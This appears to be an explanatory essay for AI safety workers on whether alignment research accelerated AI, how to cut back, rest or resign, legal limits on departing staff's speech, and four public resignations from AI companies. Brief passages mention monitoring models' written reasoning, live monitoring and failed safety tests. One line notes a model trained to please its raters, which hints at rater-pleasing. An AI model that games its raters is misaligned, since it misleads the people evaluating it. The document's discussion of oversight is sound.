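The most detailed case that the work backfired comes from a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In a 2026 LessWrong post, they argue that people hired to make AI safe did much to make it powerful. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers developed it at OpenAI as a step towards supervising more capable systems, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use. WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, attracted safety researchers partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. According to the post, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Similar work followed at DeepMind and Anthropic.

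People disagree about how much difference the technique made. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if its developers had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. The critic points to an OpenAI test in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Another researcher thinks that result probably overstates the technique's benefit, because the small model had been trained to please those same raters.

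The critic also attacks a common justification for speeding up AI development, which was that going slowly now would let unused computing power and untried ideas pile up until someone exploited them all at once in a dangerous jump, so going faster today would make progress smoother. The critic replies that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI development they worked on, while assuming that some other part would limit progress, and that if everyone reasons this way, no part is left to limit it.

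The critic argues that it is easy to bend arguments about small benefits to favour jobs that bring money, prestige and closeness to power, and admits that these were a large part of their own reason for joining OpenAI. They do not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world.

In a long reply, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output is hard for people to check, agreed that many of the examples had made AI more commercially valuable. They said they would change what they work on if research like theirs had made things worse. But they thought the post listed the downsides and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Today's models are capable of far more damage than they do, and they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it. The researcher credits some of this to earlier safety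 work.

The critic agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put this down mostly to luck and said that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can use such a calculation to show that alignment research was harmful overall, or that it helped. There is still good reason to be suspicious when someone concludes from an argument about impact that they should take the best-paid job on offer. The suspicion applies to the Anthropic researcher, who has a stake in the answer, and to some extent to the critic, whose audience and savings come partly from the same companies.

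In practice the two views differ less than they seem to. The critic still thinks alignment is a real and extremely important problem, and wants more patient scientific work on it. The Anthropic researcher thinks that helping a favoured AI company move faster is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and recommends independent groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, as well as the AI Security Institute and the companies' own safety teams. Someone who has lost faith in their employer could accept most of what both say and move to another job in the field.

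People who turn down harmful work can expect little credit for it. A researcher in Prague recalled that in early 2023 their group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write about them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. The researcher thinks few people can keep making such sacrifices for long, because they get almost no recognition for them.

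Someone already at an AI company could stay and refuse harmful tasks until the company fires them, an option discussed in the September 2026 LessWrong thread *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*. One commenter guessed that in most cases the company would never fire them but would sideline them, leaving them with little influence and some awkwardness at work. If they were doing safety research, it might be quite happy to keep them. On this view, the main reason to resign is that a person could do more elsewhere, or that the resignation itself would draw attention to the danger, as Jacob Coxon's did that month. Most resignations get no such coverage, so for most people the decision depends on whether they have somewhere better to go.

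## How to do less, pause or leave

Someone with no better job to move to can still adjust their current one. This is the least risky option to try first, because it is easy to undo and, if it isn't enough, the person has usually lost only a few weeks.

### Changing the job

One coach recommends an energy audit, which involves noting how you feel before and after each activity at work. The coach expects most people to find that about a fifth of their job, sometimes a single colleague, causes about half of the drain on their energy. The coach hired someone to take over an hour of administration and now works many more hours without tiring.

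The fractions are a rule of thumb, but the audit can be useful even if they are wrong. It doesn't help when the draining task is central to the job, since a researcher who dreads reading papers can't hand most of that reading to an assistant. It is also little use to someone so exhausted that everything drains them.

The next step is to ask the employer for a change, and the coach advises asking early. The longer someone copes without adjustments, the less they seem to need them, and if they do badly in the meantime, replacing them looks more sensible. The coach has never met anyone who asked too soon, though this is weak evidence because people who asked early and got what they wanted may never have needed a coach. The case for asking early still holds for anyone the employer wants to keep, but a fellow with two months left on a stipend has much less to bargain with. The coach, who is also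 a founder, regrets not taking hints from unhappy but agreeable staff seriously enough, so it is safer to ask for something definite, such as weekly feedback or a different project.

Some people could cut their hours but feel they have no right to. In an interview with Rodriguez, a therapist described struggling with the belief that any energy left at the end of the day is a moral error. Someone who lives by this belief is always close to exhaustion, and risks burnout and a longer absence later. Shorter hours help only if the workload shrinks too, because otherwise someone who moves to a four-day week does the same work for less pay.

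### Taking leave or changing employer

A long break helped the anonymous author in the last section realise that they wanted to quit, but it helped Ajeya Cotra much less. In *I'm never satisfied*, she describes more than nine years at the funder Coefficient Giving. She would throw herself into an ambitious project, decide after 6 to 18 months that it could achieve only a fraction of what she had hoped, then spend two to four months hating her work and looking for something better. One of these spells was so bad that she took four months' leave to sort things out, but she says she didn't manage to.

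If her low spells lasted two to four months anyway, she might have felt better after four months even without the leave. For people with a similar history, whether the same doubts return during the next project is a better test of a break than how they feel on its last day.

When she eventually resigned, her manager thought many of the 45 or so people on the AI team would worry, and encouraged her to say in her goodbye message that she believed in their work. She did believe in it, and said so, but first she sat at her desk for over an hour, holding back tears. She thought of writing that she had failed for years to be useful and would probably fail at the next place too.

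She moved to METR to work on risk assessment, and for the first time had a close-knit team working on the same thing. Her main co-author was available at all hours during the most intense writing, and for long stretches they sat side by side and wrote every word together. By talking, they solved problems that would once have left her despairing alone for weeks. But her doubts came back, and about six months after leaving, she was again asking who the report was for and whether it would come in time.

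The move made the work much easier but didn't change how Cotra judged it. Someone who recognises this pattern could look for a co-author before a new employer. The doubts may need separate treatment, and one reader recommended psychological help if such cycles cause real suffering. The doubts are also unreliable evidence about the work's value. Another reader, for example, said that an EA group in Tucson had shown Cotra's 2016 introductory talk every semester.

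### Stepping back and returning

One EA Forum post advises people who are cramming AI knowledge out of stress to stop and leave the front lines to others. It argues that people are responsible for results, not effort, and that frantic reading produces few results. Someone who won't solve alignment alone may do more good by taking distractions and burdens off the people working on it. The author admits they could be badly wrong. A commenter objected that the front line is now the effort to halt the race between AI companies, because alignment research needs more time than it has. If so, a stressed researcher who switches to campaigning would still be on the front line, and may not find it calmer.

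Stepping back need not be permanent. One person who replied to the Kagoshima developer had joined online discussions of AI risk around 1999 and mostly given up by 2004 or 2005, believing they weren't cut out for the research, though they kept reading. In 2011 they left a PhD to become a software engineer, because their wife was ill and they needed better pay. They were good at the job and kept improving, which gave them confidence. For a while they planned to fund other people's research from their earnings. In 2017 they realized they might have something to add, and took up alignment as an unpaid, part-time "hobby".

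The commenter advised the developer to keep reading and commenting in case circumstances changed. This takes little effort, except for people who become anxious when they read the news. But a gap of about twelve years won't appeal to anyone who expects AI to transform the world in three years. The commenter also wasn't sure how much their own research had mattered.

A machine learning job elsewhere is a more direct way back, as another reader told the developer. The developer had considered spending three months improving their skills and then applying for such jobs, to return to alignment later. But this was early in the Covid pandemic and they didn't want to risk their income, so they looked for ordinary software work as soon as possible. Someone who wants to take this route needs savings to cover the retraining. They also need to choose their employer carefully if they left because they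 thought their work was speeding up AI.

A third reader suggested that the developer sponsor another researcher with money, conversation and some feedback. The developer liked the idea but didn't want to decide whose proposal deserved funding, because that would mean keeping up with current research. Donating to an established fund avoids that problem.

### Preparing to leave

A person with $24,000 saved and costs of $3,000 a month can go eight months without income. If they are too worn out to apply for jobs in the first four, they have four left to find one, which is short for a career change. Anyone likely to need rest should therefore budget separately for recovery and job hunting. One person who had burned out badly thought that having a partner and friends, as well as financial security, had probably helped them recover. They advised building these early because it is hard to do after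 collapsing.

Fallback plans can also fail. An anonymous respondent to a survey by an EA group in Washington got involved in EA in 2020 and left a career they loved, working with children, for work that EA considered more important. They expected that if it went badly, they could rely on family support or return to their old career. After it had gone badly for years, family support was unavailable and they could no longer perform as well in their old job. Their remaining options paid much less for longer hours. They would give about a third of their net worth to undo the consequences.

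They wished someone had first asked them to try EA projects without dropping anything else. People leaving AI safety can likewise try a little work in another field before they resign. Anyone relying on a relative should ask how much help they can expect and for how long. It is also safer to have at least one fallback that doesn't depend on being well, since burnout can ruin an old career and a new one at the same time.

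People who believe their organisation would collapse without them can ask their manager to write a contingency plan. A chief executive can ask the board, which should know what to do if the chief executive leaves or dies suddenly. The conversation can relieve some of the guilt, even for someone who then stays. It may also sound like a resignation, so an employee who wants to avoid that can ask for a plan that covers illness. A plan helps less when nobody else can do the work, as with a senior researcher who supervises several juniors. In that case the juniors need enough notice to find another supervisor.

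A useful handover includes failed experiments, which a successor might otherwise repeat. Someone on a personal grant should check its terms and contact the funder before spending the next instalment. The funder may want the unspent money back, or may let it cover a few weeks of writing up.

### What AI company staff may say

People leaving an AI company should check what they have signed before they criticise it in public. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. It dropped those terms after press reports and public criticism. Confidentiality duties are separate from non-disparagement terms. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying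 the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not protect a post on X or a magazine essay. Anyone who wants to disclose something specific should talk to a lawyer before resigning, while they still know exactly what they have agreed to.

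### Explaining the departure

Honest accounts of leaving help people who are deciding whether to start. One reader thanked the Kagoshima developer for showing newcomers what to expect. Another, who was starting a master's degree and jumping between topics as the developer had, decided to settle on one sooner.

A LessWrong commenter described a pattern in which people try to work on alignment, fail and give up, then rebuild their beliefs around whatever makes them feel better and announce them in a way that implies others should adopt them. The commenter accepted that giving up may well be the right decision, but thought this pattern probably applied to a writer who had left alignment work and stopped calling themselves a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to extend human abilities).

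The writer replied that they still admired many transhumanist ideals and thought AI was the most important thing in the near future. They had stopped calling themselves a transhumanist because they no longer did anything to earn the label, and compared this to approving of museums without running one. They had once half-consciously hoped that AI would arrive soon and cure their anxieties, but found that therapy worked better. They hadn't meant any of this as advice, but could see how it might read that way.

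The writer's defence is convincing, and the commenter had little evidence about the writer's motives, but the pattern is still worth checking for. One person's exhaustion is a good reason for them to leave, but it is almost no evidence about whether others should stay. The claim that a line of research can't work might be a reason for everyone to leave, but it needs an argument that would persuade a colleague who is rested and well funded. Someone who first believed the claim a month after resigning should not rush to publish it.

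People who leave don't need to give colleagues a diagnosis or every reason for going. Cotra's goodbye message was sincere even though it left out her despair, which she wrote about publicly half a year later, when she had another job. But someone who has found a serious flaw in the project should tell colleagues and the funder, who may otherwise keep paying for it.

### Four public resignations

Rosie Campbell worked on AI policy at OpenAI with Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). After he left and the company dissolved their team, she told colleagues on Slack that she could no longer see a place there for her kind of work, and that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. She also praised the company for having supported unusual research, and urged those staying to take seriously that its approach to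 safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. She planned to take a break and talk to many people before choosing her next role. Futurism covered her exit as yet another departure over safety.

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In his resignation letter of February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" and ended with a poem. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. PC Gamer mocked him in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. He may have had good reasons to be vague, such as protecting colleagues, but the letter gave outsiders little they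 could check or act on.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 drew by far the most attention, worked on pretraining rather than safety. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he spent three years on this stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and left the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up equity there that would have vested two months later. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

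Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate given that pressure, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he never called it fake. He had seen the race and his colleagues' beliefs first-hand, but he was predicting that corners would be cut.

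Several colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Within about two days, US senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Sharma's letter got about 1 million in 48 hours. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which made a very similar complaint in equally plain words, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's post came at the right time, since by September 2026 most Americans already opposed new data centres near them. Chance may have helped too, because posts that spread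 early tend to keep spreading, whether or not they are true. A person planning to resign can't count on similar timing or luck.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work. His case differs from the pattern in the LessWrong comment because his stated reason for leaving was the companies' conduct, not his own exhaustion. But his call applies most directly to people who do pretraining research, as he did. When they quit, the company has fewer people making its models more capable, whereas losing a safety researcher may leave it with fewer people looking for the models' faults.

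David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the following month after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning but faulted OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

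OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It is unclear whether the essay prompted any of this. OpenAI had already shelved a model launch that week after the model failed the company's safety tests.

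Robinson's criticism is the easiest of the four to act on, because he identified a practice, explained why it would keep failing and pointed to an industry that does better. An employee who can't publish in a national magazine can make the same three points in a memo to their manager and successor, preferably before their last day, while people can still ask questions.
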